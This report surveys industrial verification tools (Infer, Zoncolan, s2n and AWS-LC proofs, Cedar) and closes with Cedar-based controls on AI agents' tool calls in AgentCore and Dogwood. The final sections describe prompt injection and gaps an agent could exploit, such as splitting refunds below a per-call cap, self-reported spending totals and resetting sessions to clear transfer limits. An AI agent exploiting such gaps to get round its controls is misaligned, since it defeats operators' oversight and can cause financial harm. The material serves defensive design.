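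Zoncolan's rules change over time. Its developers started from a list of past security incidents and asked how an analysis could have caught each one. When a security engineer discovers a new kind of vulnerability, the developers write a rule for it if they can, refine it with the engineer, and enable it on all runs. Zoncolan then searches the whole codebase for existing examples of the vulnerability.

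This is closer to amending a safety specification than most of Infer's work is, because the property changes and existing code has to be checked against the new one. The 30 minutes cover only the automated analysis. People still have to write the rule, remove false alarms and repair code that breaks the rule.

Security engineers first use a new rule to search the existing code, and the developers add it to the checks on diffs once it is reliable enough. In 2019 about a third of the rule categories had reached that stage. For the most reliable categories, Zoncolan comments directly on the diff. Other alarms go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change.

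Over six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe issues at diff time and found 122 in code already merged, even though fewer rules were active at diff time. Facebook's engineers reported that Zoncolan accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs they detected, more than either manual security reviews or the bug bounty program. These are the company's own figures, and the number of severe bugs that all three methods missed is unknown.

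### The price of speed

Infer and Zoncolan search for bugs but do not prove that none remain. Facebook's engineers knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan's rules should have caught but didn't, partly because of errors in the tool and gaps in its model of the code. They made no claim about the total number of missed bugs, which is hard to estimate in any large codebase.

Facebook came to accept this limit while developing RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for data races. According to O'Hearn, the original goal in 2016 was to prove automatically that hundreds of thousands of classes (units of code) were safe to run concurrently, and to keep the proofs up to date as the code changed. Then the Android News Feed engineers asked for help because they were about to convert a large part of the app to run several tasks at once. They couldn't wait another year for the proof tool.

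The team dropped the goal of finding every race and built RacerD, a faster tool that reported races developers could act on. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. But RacerD is not sound, so code may still contain a race when it reports nothing. Amazon made the opposite choice for Block Public Access and kept soundness.

RacerD was still very useful. Developers fixed over 2,500 of the issues it found in the year to March 2018. In that time, Facebook observed only three data races in its Android apps that RacerD had missed, all because of errors in RacerD itself. That count would not include races that caused no visible problem.

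O'Hearn also measured the trade-off between speed and coverage in Pulse, another Infer analysis. Pulse follows different possible paths through a program and limits how many separate cases it keeps. On a codebase of hundreds of thousands of lines, it ran 2.75 times as fast with a limit of 20 as with a limit of 50, and still found 97% of the issues. That trade-off may suit a tool that helps programmers, but it would be a poor choice for a safety guarantee, because an adversary could look for the other 3%.

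The number of reports Infer produces isn't reliable evidence that it has examined the code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested two Infer releases on several thousand cases from a decade of C and C++ code. The older release could not build the code in 232 cases and the newer one in 108, mostly because parts of the project kept in separate repositories were missing. Even a completed run did not show that Infer had analysed the vulnerable code. Infer is less likely to miss code at Facebook, where a separate system already builds every change, but an outside auditor couldn't take an empty report to mean that Infer had checked the code and found nothing.

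Another limitation, according to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), is that Infer and Google's similar platform, Tricorder, don't adjust their analysis based on what happens when the software runs. Infer can reuse stored summaries, but a crash during testing doesn't automatically make it analyze the code responsible more closely.

### The proofs of s2n

Amazon's s2n is a small library for TLS, the protocol that protects most connections on the web. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code when engineers from Amazon and the verification company Galois described its proofs in 2018. One proof shows that the library's HMAC code computes the function defined in the published standard. HMAC is a method for checking who sent a message and whether anybody has altered it.

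The top layer of the proof shows that the HMAC function is secure, given some assumptions. The layers below it are increasingly detailed specifications, and the bottom layer is the C code. The upper layers rarely change, because the standard had been updated only once since 2002, and that update didn't change what HMAC computes. The engineers therefore wrote some of the upper proofs by hand in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and they rerun them only if the specification changes.

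The code changes all the time, so they automated the bottom layer. A tool called SAW translates the C code into a logical formula and uses SMT solvers to show that it gives the same result as the specification. SAW compares results, so the programmers can rewrite the calculation without changing the proof:

| Edit | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|
| A function calculates the same result in a different way | It often passes without changes |
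| A data structure gains a field that doesn't affect the calculation, such as one used for logging | It passes without changes |
| A function takes different arguments | Somebody has to edit the proof script, usually only slightly |
| A data structure gains a field that affects the calculation | Somebody has to add the field to the proof script and the specification |
| A mistake changes the result | It fails, and the programmer has to correct the code |

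The HMAC proofs take ten minutes on average. They cover six hash functions (the calculations on which HMAC depends), with three key sizes for each function and six message sizes for each key size, which makes 108 combinations. The proofs assume that the code for the hash functions is correct.

SAW can handle only one message size at a time, and messages can be up to 16 kilobytes long. The engineers thought it might be feasible to check every size once, but doing so after each edit would take too long. They chose sizes that exercise every branch of the code and accepted that the result falls short of a full proof. Continuous checking therefore reduced coverage for s2n too, though much less than it did for Infer.

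From November 2016 until the engineers published their account, the proofs ran 956 times and needed three manual updates. Each update was ready before the code review ended. These figures slightly overstate how robust the proofs are, because many of the runs involved no change to the code that the proofs cover.

To catch proofs that pass for the wrong reason, the engineers also keep a set of deliberately faulty versions of the code and check that the proofs fail on each one. One of these versions contains a real bug that the proof work had uncovered.

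The proofs for Amazon's larger cryptographic library, AWS-LC, have needed more repairs. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, reported about 16 proof fixes for 616 proposed changes in 2023, or roughly one for every 39. AWS-LC contains code written for particular processors, and some of its optimisations need a person to guide the proof. All the proofs have to pass before anyone can submit a change, and a full run takes about 30 minutes.

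In return, programmers can optimise the code more aggressively without worrying that they will break it. Peng reports that a formally verified library for arithmetic on very large numbers nearly doubled the speed of one common operation on Amazon's processors.

Writing the proofs took much longer than maintaining them. The s2n engineers spent about three months on HMAC, three on a random number generator and eight on the TLS handshake, in which two computers set up a secure connection. They spent part of that time learning the code and improving the tools. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill say in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Galois's proofs need careful initial design but can often run again automatically after the code changes.

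In *Formal Reasoning*, O'Hearn calls this a "pay upfront" approach, because developers have to write many specifications and complete the proofs before they see any benefit. He would prefer "pay as you go" verification, in which each bit of extra effort brings a measurable gain, but thinks techniques for proving full correctness this way are lacking.

Amazon also uses lighter checks on a larger scale. *Continuous compliance* describes tools that look for misuse of encryption and similar violations of security standards. AWS ran them on over 68 million lines of code, and auditors accepted the results as evidence.

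The record of s2n and AWS-LC is good evidence that a well-designed proof can survive most edits to a program, but much weaker evidence about amendments to a specification. The s2n proofs that took the most work depend on the HMAC standard, which almost never changes, and the engineers would have to revisit them if it did. An AI safety specification would be near the top of a similar chain of specifications and proofs, and people would probably amend it much more often.

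### Developments since 2025

In early 2025, developers broke the s2n proof of HMAC by replacing the library's old way of calling OpenSSL's hash functions with a newer one. In the project issue *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, lrstewart explained that the proof depended heavily on the exact layout of OpenSSL's old data structures. The definition of HMAC had not changed, so this was purely a maintenance problem. lrstewart suggested updating the proof or dropping s2n's own version of HMAC, which would have made the proof unnecessary.

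AWS-LC has meanwhile gained verified code for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. According to Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale*, one tool checks the C code and another checks the assembly code, which programmers write by hand for each type of processor. The proofs show that the assembly code computes the right results, but for much of the C code they show only that it uses memory and data types safely. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the verified version, whose assembly code a program had heavily rearranged for speed, is 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier versions on Amazon's processors.

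These proofs cover selected parts of each library. Rogers's *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* describes how a security company ran its AI analyser on AWS-LC and s2n after finding 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. A flaw in unverified code wouldn't contradict any of Amazon's proofs, but customers who hear that a library is "formally verified" may assume the proofs cover all of it.

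The number of code changes at Meta is growing quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that partly automates the review of changes that seem unlikely to cause harm. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes AI models that write the corrections reviewers ask for. Meta trained these models on its own code and reviewers' comments.

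The case for reporting bugs at diff time could be weaker if an AI system corrects the code. Both of the developers' explanations for Infer's 70% fix rate concern human attention, and an AI system may handle a nightly list of bugs just as well as reports at diff time. But a nightly run would still find bugs only after they had entered the shared code, and with more changes each day, more bugs could build up between runs.

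## Cedar, a policy language restricted so that it can be analysed

Zelkova's developers had to work with a language that AWS customers already used, so they couldn't remove the features that are difficult for solvers. AWS designed Cedar, a newer policy language, with analysis in mind from the start. Application developers use it to write the access rules for their own software, such as who may edit a shared to-do list. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals for the language: people should be able to state the rules they need, the engine should decide requests quickly, mistakes should be hard to make, and tools should be able to analyse policies precisely. The paper notes that the first goal conflicts with the other three.

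How easily a policy language can be analysed depends more on which features it has than on how many. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes AWS's older policy language as much simpler than Cedar, because it has no nested expressions, no groups within groups and no user-defined types. Yet Zelkova's encoding of the older language is sound but incomplete, while Cedar's encoding is both sound and complete.

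### Permit, forbid and the entity store

Torlak's example is LearnEd, an imaginary online school. One policy lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

Another keeps users without a premium plan out of premium courses (`!` means "not"):

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"Premium")
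when { !(principal has premiumPlan) };
```

As in AWS's older language, a request succeeds if it matches at least one permit policy and no forbid policy.

Users, courses and categories are entities. The application gives Cedar an entity store, which records each entity's attributes, such as a course's level, and the groups the entity belongs to. Groups can belong to other groups, but not in a cycle. Suppose "Lean 101" is a level-100 course in the CS category, so anyone may take it. If the school adds it to the Premium category, users without a premium plan lose access, even though nobody has edited a policy.

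### Schemas and types

If a policy reads an attribute that doesn't exist, perhaps because somebody misspelt its name, evaluating it produces an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar then ignores that policy when it makes its decision. This is safe for a permit policy, because Cedar refuses requests by default. But if a spelling mistake makes Cedar ignore a forbid policy, Cedar could allow a request that the policy was meant to block.

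Cedar's validator catches such mistakes before the policy takes effect. It compares the policy with a schema, in which the developer lists the types of entity, their attributes, and the types of user and resource that each action involves. LearnEd's schema states that every course has a level, that a user may or may not have a premium plan, and that a user can "take" a course. The validator rejects policies that contain misspelt names or operations on the wrong type of value, such as adding a number to a date. It also rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first using `has` to check that it exists.

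The validator checks a policy separately for each action, which avoids false alarms. For example, one policy for a to-do app allows a request if the action is GetList and the user is among the list's readers. The action CreateList applies to the app itself, which has no readers. When the validator checks the policy for CreateList, the test for GetList must fail, so the validator ignores the part about readers.

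AWS used Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, to prove that a validated policy never causes a type error. According to AWS, the proof has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days. Other errors are still possible, for instance when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers.

### What Cedar leaves out

The design papers and proposals give reasons for several omissions:

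- Loops: AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that Cedar excludes loops to limit the time a decision takes. The number of steps usually grows in proportion to the size of the input, and at worst with its square, when a policy compares sets.
- Changes to data: a policy can't alter the application's data. One policy therefore can't affect another, so the engine can evaluate them in parallel and people can read them in any order.
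- Files and networks: a policy can't read files or contact other computers, which makes it safer to run policies that somebody else wrote.
- Null values: Cutler and colleagues considered returning a null when a policy reads an attribute of a missing entity. They decided against it because null values have caused so many errors in other languages, including the crashes that Infer looks for.
- Subtypes of entities: a developer can't declare that every "Manager" is also an "Employee" and inherits its attributes. This keeps the translation into formulas manageable.
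- Tests on every member of a set: these can require formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every x", and solvers can't always decide them.

The need for quantifiers also delayed Cedar's support for dates. apg and khieta (2024) proposed a type that stored the year, month, day, hour and so on as separate parts. Each part has to stay within its range, such as 1 to 12 for the month. Cedar allows sets of any type, so the solver would have needed a quantifier to apply this rule to every date in a set. A reviewer replied that the proposal was "out of bounds of what's analyzable". Cedar later added dates through a different proposal.

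### From a policy to a formula

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates a policy into a formula for an SMT solver. It relies on the schema, because it needs to know the type of each value to choose a matching type in the solver:

| In Cedar | In the formula |
|---|---|
| Whole number | Row of 64 bits |
| Text | String |
| Set | Set |
| Entity, such as a course | Object with a type and a name |
| Optional attribute | Either a value or "none" |

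The compiler represents the user and the resource as variables. It represents the entity store as functions such as `level(c)`, which gives the level of course c, and `groups(c)`, which gives every category that contains c, directly or indirectly. The solver can assign any values to these functions, so one formula covers every request and every entity store that fits the schema.

Suppose LearnEd has only the permit policy, and the school wants to know whether it allows anything at all. The compiler treats each action separately, so for "take" it can drop the test on the action. Two conditions remain:

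```
CS is in groups(resource)
and level(resource) = "100"
```

The solver returns SAT, and its answer yields a concrete example in which a user named Alice takes "Lean 101", a level-100 course in the CS category.

With both policies in force, the school might want to prove that nobody without a premium plan can take a premium course. A violation would have to satisfy this formula:

```
CS is in groups(resource) and level(resource) = "100"
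and not (Premium is in groups(resource) and plan(principal) = none)
and Premium is in groups(resource) and plan(principal) = none
```

The first line is the permit policy, the second means that the forbid policy doesn't apply, and the third describes the violation. The second and third lines contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT. The property holds for every user and course, including those the school hasn't created yet.

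### Groups within groups

Because the solver is free to choose the groups, it could choose ones that cannot exist. For example, a policy might require team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real entity store allows this, but a solver without rules about group membership would report it as possible.

The obvious solution is to add a rule such as "for every team x, x is not in x". But this rule has a quantifier, which would make the problem undecidable and lead to timeouts. Cutler and colleagues instead apply the rules only to the entities that the policy can reach, here A and B:

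1. A is not in groups(A), and B is not in groups(B).
2. If B is in groups(A), then everything in groups(B) is also in groups(A).
3. If A is in groups(B), then everything in groups(A) is also in groups(B).

The policy requires B to be in groups(A) and A to be in groups(B). By rule 2, A is then in groups(A), which contradicts rule 1. The solver correctly returns UNSAT without using quantifiers.

The solver may still put entities that the policy can't reach into impossible groups. In the LearnEd example, it put the category "All" inside itself. Torlak's tool corrects this before showing the example, by keeping the solver's choices for the entities that matter to the policy and removing all other entities from their groups.

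### What AWS has proved

Cedar's analysis is sound, so any property it proves holds for every possible request and entity store. It is also complete, so every counterexample it reports is a real violation. The formulas are decidable, so a correct solver can always find the right answer given enough time and memory.

By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved this only on paper and were still working on the Lean proofs. AWS released the compiler with machine-checked proofs in 2025, and Torlak describes the finished framework, SymCert, which covers all of Cedar 4.4. An earlier attempt in another proof language, Dafny, took about 8,000 lines to cover part of Cedar and was fragile and hard to maintain.

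The Lean version divides the main theorem into two simpler claims. The first is that the compiler gives the same answer as Cedar's evaluator when it receives actual values instead of unknowns. The second is that filling in the unknowns before compiling gives the same result as filling them in afterwards. Together they show that the formula agrees with the policy for every choice of values. Given these claims, the main theorem's proof takes four lines, although all of SymCert's proofs total 21,747 lines and took 505 person-hours.

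These proofs depend on three assumptions:

- The solver is correct. SymCert accepts an UNSAT answer from cvc5 without checking a proof of it.
- The entity store is well formed. It contains every entity that the policies and the request mention, and no group contains itself.
- The running software matches the Lean version. AWS runs a translation into the programming language Rust and compares the two every day on random inputs.

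Similar tests of Cedar's other components had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, so the last assumption needs continual checking.

### What has to be proved again

As with Zelkova, nobody has to write a new proof when a policy changes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing app with one long policy that lets people view their own files and any image that isn't private. A developer splits it into two permit policies, one for owners and one for images, and a forbid policy for private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the forbid policy also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. When the developer applies the restriction only to the policy for images, the tool confirms that the two versions are equivalent.

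A change to the schema can also break an earlier result, even if no policy changes. Cutler and colleagues replaced a policy for two actions, writing and sorting issues in a code repository, with a separate policy for each. The two versions were equivalent until somebody added a new action to the "write" group. The original policy covered everything in the group, but the replacements named only the two actions.

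Adding a new kind of question takes some human work. Torlak wrote five analyses in less than an hour, including ones that check whether two sets of policies are equivalent and whether they overlap. Proving the analyses correct took another seven hours.

Changing the language itself takes longer, because developers have to update both Cedar's formal model and the proofs about the compiler:

| New feature | Work on Cedar's model | Work on SymCert |
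|---|---|---|
| Entity types with a fixed list of members | 3 days | A few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 26 days | 8 days |
| Tags on entities | 1 day | 4 days |

A developer who was new to Lean did the eight days of work on dates. These figures come from the tool's own developer and are partly estimated from records of code changes. They suggest that AWS can extend a verified language in days or weeks if its developers organise the proofs well, but each of these features had to fit within what solvers can decide.

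### Fast decisions and fast proofs

Cedar's restrictions make two different tasks faster. One is deciding a single request, when the engine knows all the relevant facts. The other is proving something about every possible request. Some restrictions help with both tasks and others with only one:

| Restriction | Deciding one request | Proving something about all requests |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | Limits the time | Lets the compiler turn each policy into a finite formula |
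| No changes to data | Allows parallel evaluation | Means the formula needs only one state of the data |
| A fixed place for naming the user and resource | Lets the engine skip irrelevant policies | Helps little, if at all |
| Types from a schema | Not required | Required by the compiler |
| No tests on every member of a set | Helps little, since checking a set is usually quick | Avoids quantifiers |

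The row on types is easy to verify because Cedar can run policies that have never passed validation, but the symbolic compiler can't translate them.

Cutler and colleagues, who all did the work at AWS, measured both kinds of speed. For single requests, they compared Cedar with two open-source languages, OpenFGA and Rego. OpenFGA defines access through relationships, such as "owner" or "member". Rego is a more general language based on Datalog, in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. They tested the languages on models of Google Drive and GitHub that came with OpenFGA, and on AWS's own to-do app. For each size of each application, they generated 200 random datasets, with 500 requests for each, and confirmed that all three engines gave the same answers.

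Cedar was between 28.7 and 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA, and between 42.8 and 80.8 times as fast as Rego. It also slowed down less as the Google Drive example grew:

| Engine | Median time with 5 users, groups, documents and folders each | Median time with 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 microseconds | 5 microseconds |
| OpenFGA | 89 microseconds | 219 microseconds |
| Rego | 76 microseconds | 676 microseconds |

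The comparison somewhat favours Cedar. OpenFGA's developers told the team that the in-memory storage used in the test was mainly for debugging and that they had not optimised it. Rego has no built-in way to follow groups within groups, so it had to search them during each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that working out the groups beforehand would have helped Rego a great deal. Even the slowest median in this table is under a millisecond, which is probably fast enough for many applications.

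The same team timed equivalence checks on rewritten policies to measure how quickly a solver can prove something, which the earlier results do not show. For each application, they tested one correct rewrite and one that contained a mistake. The median times for these six tests ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds, including the translation.

Torlak later tested a demonstration tool on eight example applications from Cedar's developers. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest example needed 448 queries, which took seven seconds in total on a four-core computer. The tool found two possible mistakes in each of three applications, such as a policy that had no effect because another one already covered it. The times aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the questions and computers were different.

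None of the eight applications had more than 15 policies. The tool compares policies in pairs, so the number of queries could grow roughly with the square of the number of policies. AWS tested Zelkova on a million real questions but has not published comparable timings for large sets of Cedar policies in real use.

### A rule that Rego can state and Cedar can't

Suppose a request comes with a set of network port numbers, and the administrator wants to allow it only if every port is at least 8000. Rego has a keyword for this:

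```
every port in input.portNumbers { port >= 8000 }
```

Cedar has no equivalent. A policy can test each member of a set written in the policy itself, but not each member of a set that arrives with the request, because the policy's author doesn't know how many members that set will have.

Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to write this rule. The developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and revised it, but found that even the revised version was not analysable. They rejected it in May 2024 to keep their proofs. Speed of evaluation was not the obstacle, since the engine would have gone through the set only once.

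A narrower version that allowed comparisons only with constants might have worked, and it would have covered the port rule because 8000 is a constant. The developers considered it but weren't sure it would be useful enough. AWS's older language has an operator of this kind, ForAllValues, which opened the queue to everyone in Backes and colleagues' example. Leaving it out of Cedar therefore deprives users of a useful feature but also removes one way to make a dangerous mistake.

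Rego's users can also define their own ways to combine rules and settle conflicts between them, but they must then decide what "allow" and "deny" mean in their policies, which can make the policies harder for others to understand. In the worst case, the time to reach a decision grows exponentially, and a small edit can slow a policy down unexpectedly. Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build because no algorithm can determine whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent. That result concerns Datalog in general, so it does not rule out an analyser for a simpler subset of Rego.

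### Calculating the answer outside the policy

An advocate of restricted languages could reply that the policy doesn't need to do the hard part. The application could find the lowest port number and include it in the request:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { context.lowestPort >= 8000 };
```

This policy is easy for the engine to evaluate and for the solver to analyse. But the proof covers only how the policy uses the number, not whether the application calculated it correctly. The solver does not rule out a request that contains port 22 but has its lowest port recorded as 9000. The same limit applies when a service supplies a download count to a policy in AWS's older language.

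Somebody therefore has to test or verify the application's code, which may contain loops and other features that Cedar leaves out. Cutler and colleagues similarly criticise Rego, noting that working out group membership beforehand would make it faster but would move part of the access logic out of the policy. Cedar also depends on the application for such facts, since the entity store has to list the groups correctly.

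In Cedar's version of the Google Drive example, sharing a folder changes the data in the entity store but not the policies. A proof about the policies covers every possible entity store, so it remains valid however often people share folders. But the proof can't show that people shared the folders with the right people.

Cedar's security guide makes users responsible for the schema and the data, and tells them to keep attackers from changing the policies or the data. It gives the example of a policy that grants access to the username "alice". If Alice leaves and a new employee receives the same username, the new employee also receives Alice's permissions, even though every proof about the policy is still correct.

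Some of the data that a Cedar policy checks is more trustworthy than the rest. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount that depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from a login token that the AI model placing the order can't alter, but the model supplies the order size. Cedar can reject an order that is too small, but it can't check whether the customer asked for that many items.

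What the application calculates outside the policy also affects how easily people can amend the rule. If the application supplies the lowest port, the administrator can raise the limit from 8000 to 9000 by editing the policy, and Cedar's tools can compare the two versions. If the application instead supplies a single true-or-false value, "all ports are acceptable", the limit is in the application's code. A programmer can then change the limit without changing the policy, and Cedar's tools would report that the policies before and after are equivalent.

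## Policies for the tool calls of AI agents

AWS now also uses Cedar to control AI agents. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop. The language model chooses a tool, such as one that issues refunds. A program then calls the tool, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Nobody can predict with certainty which tool the model will choose or what values it will supply. An attacker can also mislead the model by hiding commands in a message or document that it reads, which is called prompt injection.

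AWS therefore advises customers to treat the model as untrusted and to put the controls outside it. Its product for this is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway sits between agents and their tools. Once a customer attaches Cedar policies, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policies don't permit. AWS released a preview in December 2025. The product became generally available in thirteen regions on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

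### From a tool call to a request

The gateway turns each tool call into an ordinary Cedar request:

| Part of the request | What it is in AgentCore |
|---|---|
| Principal | The user or AWS identity that has logged in |
| Action | The tool |
| Resource | The gateway |
| Context | The values that the model supplies to the tool |

Suppose a shop's customer service agent tries to refund $700, and this is the only policy about refunds:

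```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The gateway refuses the call. The model's reasons make no difference, and neither does anything a customer or attacker has told it.

AgentCore generates the schema for these policies from the tools' descriptions, which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The resulting vocabulary is small. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, customers can't define new entity types, and the only context a policy can use is the tool's input, though AWS also documents a way to read the clock. AWS's *Limitations* adds that policies can't contain regular expressions or floating-point numbers, and that a policy engine, which stores a gateway's policies, can hold up to 1,000 policies.

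### What AWS checks, and when

AWS runs different checks at different moments:

| Moment | Check |
|---|---|
| A customer describes a rule in English | A language model drafts a Cedar policy, the validator compares it with the schema, and a solver looks for logical errors |
| A customer adds or updates a policy | The validator checks it against the schema, and in strict mode a solver analyses it together with all the other policies |
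| The agent lists its tools | The gateway leaves out every tool that the policies would always refuse |
| The agent calls a tool | Cedar's engine evaluates that call |

The solver can catch mistakes that a draft's author would easily miss. One of AWS's example policies allows refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and the tier is "Platinum". The author meant "or", and since nobody has both tiers, the policy allows nothing. Another allows a discount if the order has at least 100 items, if it has fewer than 100, or if the customer is a Platinum member. The first two conditions cover every order, so the third has no effect. AWS sends such findings back to the language model, which corrects the draft.

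AWS reports that this loop makes drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. The solver cannot check whether a draft matches what the customer meant. If the model turned "refunds under $500" into "refunds under $5,000", the policy would still allow some refunds and refuse others, so the solver would detect no logical error.

Some errors appear only when policies are combined. In a third example, one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The second forbids every refund that the first permits, so the first has no effect.

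This analysis is optional. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two modes. In the strict mode, FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS, AgentCore rejects a policy if the solver finds a problem, while in IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS it runs only the schema checks. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, an outside tester used IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS for a policy that blocks violent content. One trial is weak evidence of what real customers do, but it shows that a policy can take effect at the gateway without being analysed by a solver.

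### An exception with an extra condition

The solver can also compare an amended policy with the old one. In AWS's example, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited editions. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. With q for the number of units and L for "the order includes a limited edition", the two versions are:

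```
Before:  q >= 50 and not L
After:   q >= 50 and not (L and q > 200)
```

The extra condition lets the gateway allow some discounts it used to refuse, even though it makes the policy look stricter. If a customer orders 73 units of a limited edition, L is true, so the exception in the old version applies and the gateway refuses the discount. In the new version, the exception also requires an order of more than 200 units, so it doesn't apply and the gateway allows the discount.

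The query "After and not Before" is satisfiable, and its solutions are all the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units. The reverse query is unsatisfiable, so nobody loses a discount. Adding a network condition to the deny statement in the course policy is the same mistake.

AWS's tool returns this table, which also covers an unchanged policy on refunds:

| Principal type | Action | Resource type | Status |
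|---|---|---|---|
| OAuthUser | ProcessRefund | Gateway | Equivalent |
| OAuthUser | ApplyBulkDiscount | Gateway | More permissive |

A reviewer can see from the table which tool to look at, but not which orders are affected. The 73-unit order comes from AWS's explanation of the example.

AWS offers the comparison as an open-source command-line tool. For policy updates, AWS documents solver checks for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective, but no comparison with the previous version. The amended discount policy would probably pass these checks, because it still refuses many orders. A customer who wants to catch this kind of mistake apparently has to run the comparison separately, for instance in a deployment pipeline.

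### Sequences of permitted calls

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so a limit of $500 per refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing ten refunds of $499. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives similar cases, in which every call satisfies the policy but the combination causes harm. An agent looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different one, or it places a series of orders, each just below the approval threshold.

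In an ordinary application, a programmer could keep a running total and pass it to Cedar in the context. AgentCore has no obvious place for this, because the context contains only the tool's input. That input comes from the model, so a policy that used a total from it would depend on the model to report its own spending accurately.

Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. AWS calls these temporal conditions, and a policy that contains one is a temporal policy. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so customers don't have to rewrite their existing Cedar policies.

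### A sale that needs approval

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if somebody approved the sale within the past hour. With the names shortened and the fields reordered, it reads:

```
permit (principal, action == "SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h "ApproveSale"::response {
    output.approved: true,
    input.shares:    context.input.shares,
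    input.stock:     context.input.stock,
    eventResource:   resource
  }
};
```

The gateway records the agent's calls as a list of events. A "request" event means the agent asked to use a tool, a "response" event means the tool finished successfully, and an "error" event means the gateway refused the call or the tool failed. Response events also contain the tool's output.

The condition holds at time t if the record contains an event that meets all of these requirements:

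- It is a response from ApproveSale.
- It happened no more than one hour before t.
- It went through the same gateway as the sale.
- Its stock and number of shares are the same as in the sale.
- Its output says that the sale was approved.

Suppose somebody approves the sale of 100 shares of stock A at 10:00, and no other policy permits sales:

| Time | The agent tries to sell | Decision | Reason |
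|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | 100 shares of A | Allow | The approval matches |
| 10:45 | 150 shares of A | Deny | The number of shares is different |
| 10:50 | 100 shares of A again | Allow | The approval is still less than an hour old |
| 11:10 | 100 shares of A | Deny | The approval is too old |

The third line in the table may surprise whoever wrote the policy. Under the policy, a sale doesn't use up the approval, so the agent can repeat the sale until the hour ends. Another operator, `since`, can prevent this by requiring that the agent has completed no sale since the latest approval. Dogwood can also count earlier events or add up a value, such as the amount of each transfer. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, AWS built these operators on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements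 about the order and timing of events.

A policy's author has to choose carefully between requests and responses. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which a policy caps transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished:

| Request | Total if the policy adds up responses | Decision | Total if the policy adds up requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
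| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The two policies differ by one word, but the first lets $6,000 through. An approval meant for a single sale could have a similar weakness. If the policy matches completed sales, a second sale could pass while the first is still running. If it matches requests instead, each sale would block itself, because the gateway includes the current request in the record.

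AWS's documents also seem inconsistent about whether refused calls count as requests. *Authoring temporal policies* states that the gateway records a request event for each "authorized" request, but *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts refused attempts too. Under a limit of three refunds an hour, this difference could determine whether an agent that keeps retrying stays blocked.

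### Whose history counts

A temporal condition covers only the events in one session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the application chooses an ID for the session and sends it with each request. The gateway combines the ID with the user's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same ID still have separate histories. A session expires after 24 hours without activity. If the engine contains a temporal policy, the gateway rejects any request without an ID.

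Agents that run on AgentCore may call further tools through the gateway. AWS then passes the session ID in a signed token that the agent can't alter, though only within a single AWS account and region. If the gateway doesn't require users to log in, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history, and AWS describes temporal policies in that case as "advisory only".

Whoever chooses the session ID can also start a new session with an empty history. This is safe when a permit policy requires an earlier event, such as the approval of a sale, because the gateway refuses the sale until somebody approves it again. But it removes the restriction when a forbid policy depends on earlier events. For example, the tally for a cap on transfers restarts at zero, and AWS warns that such a cap is not a security control against a determined caller.

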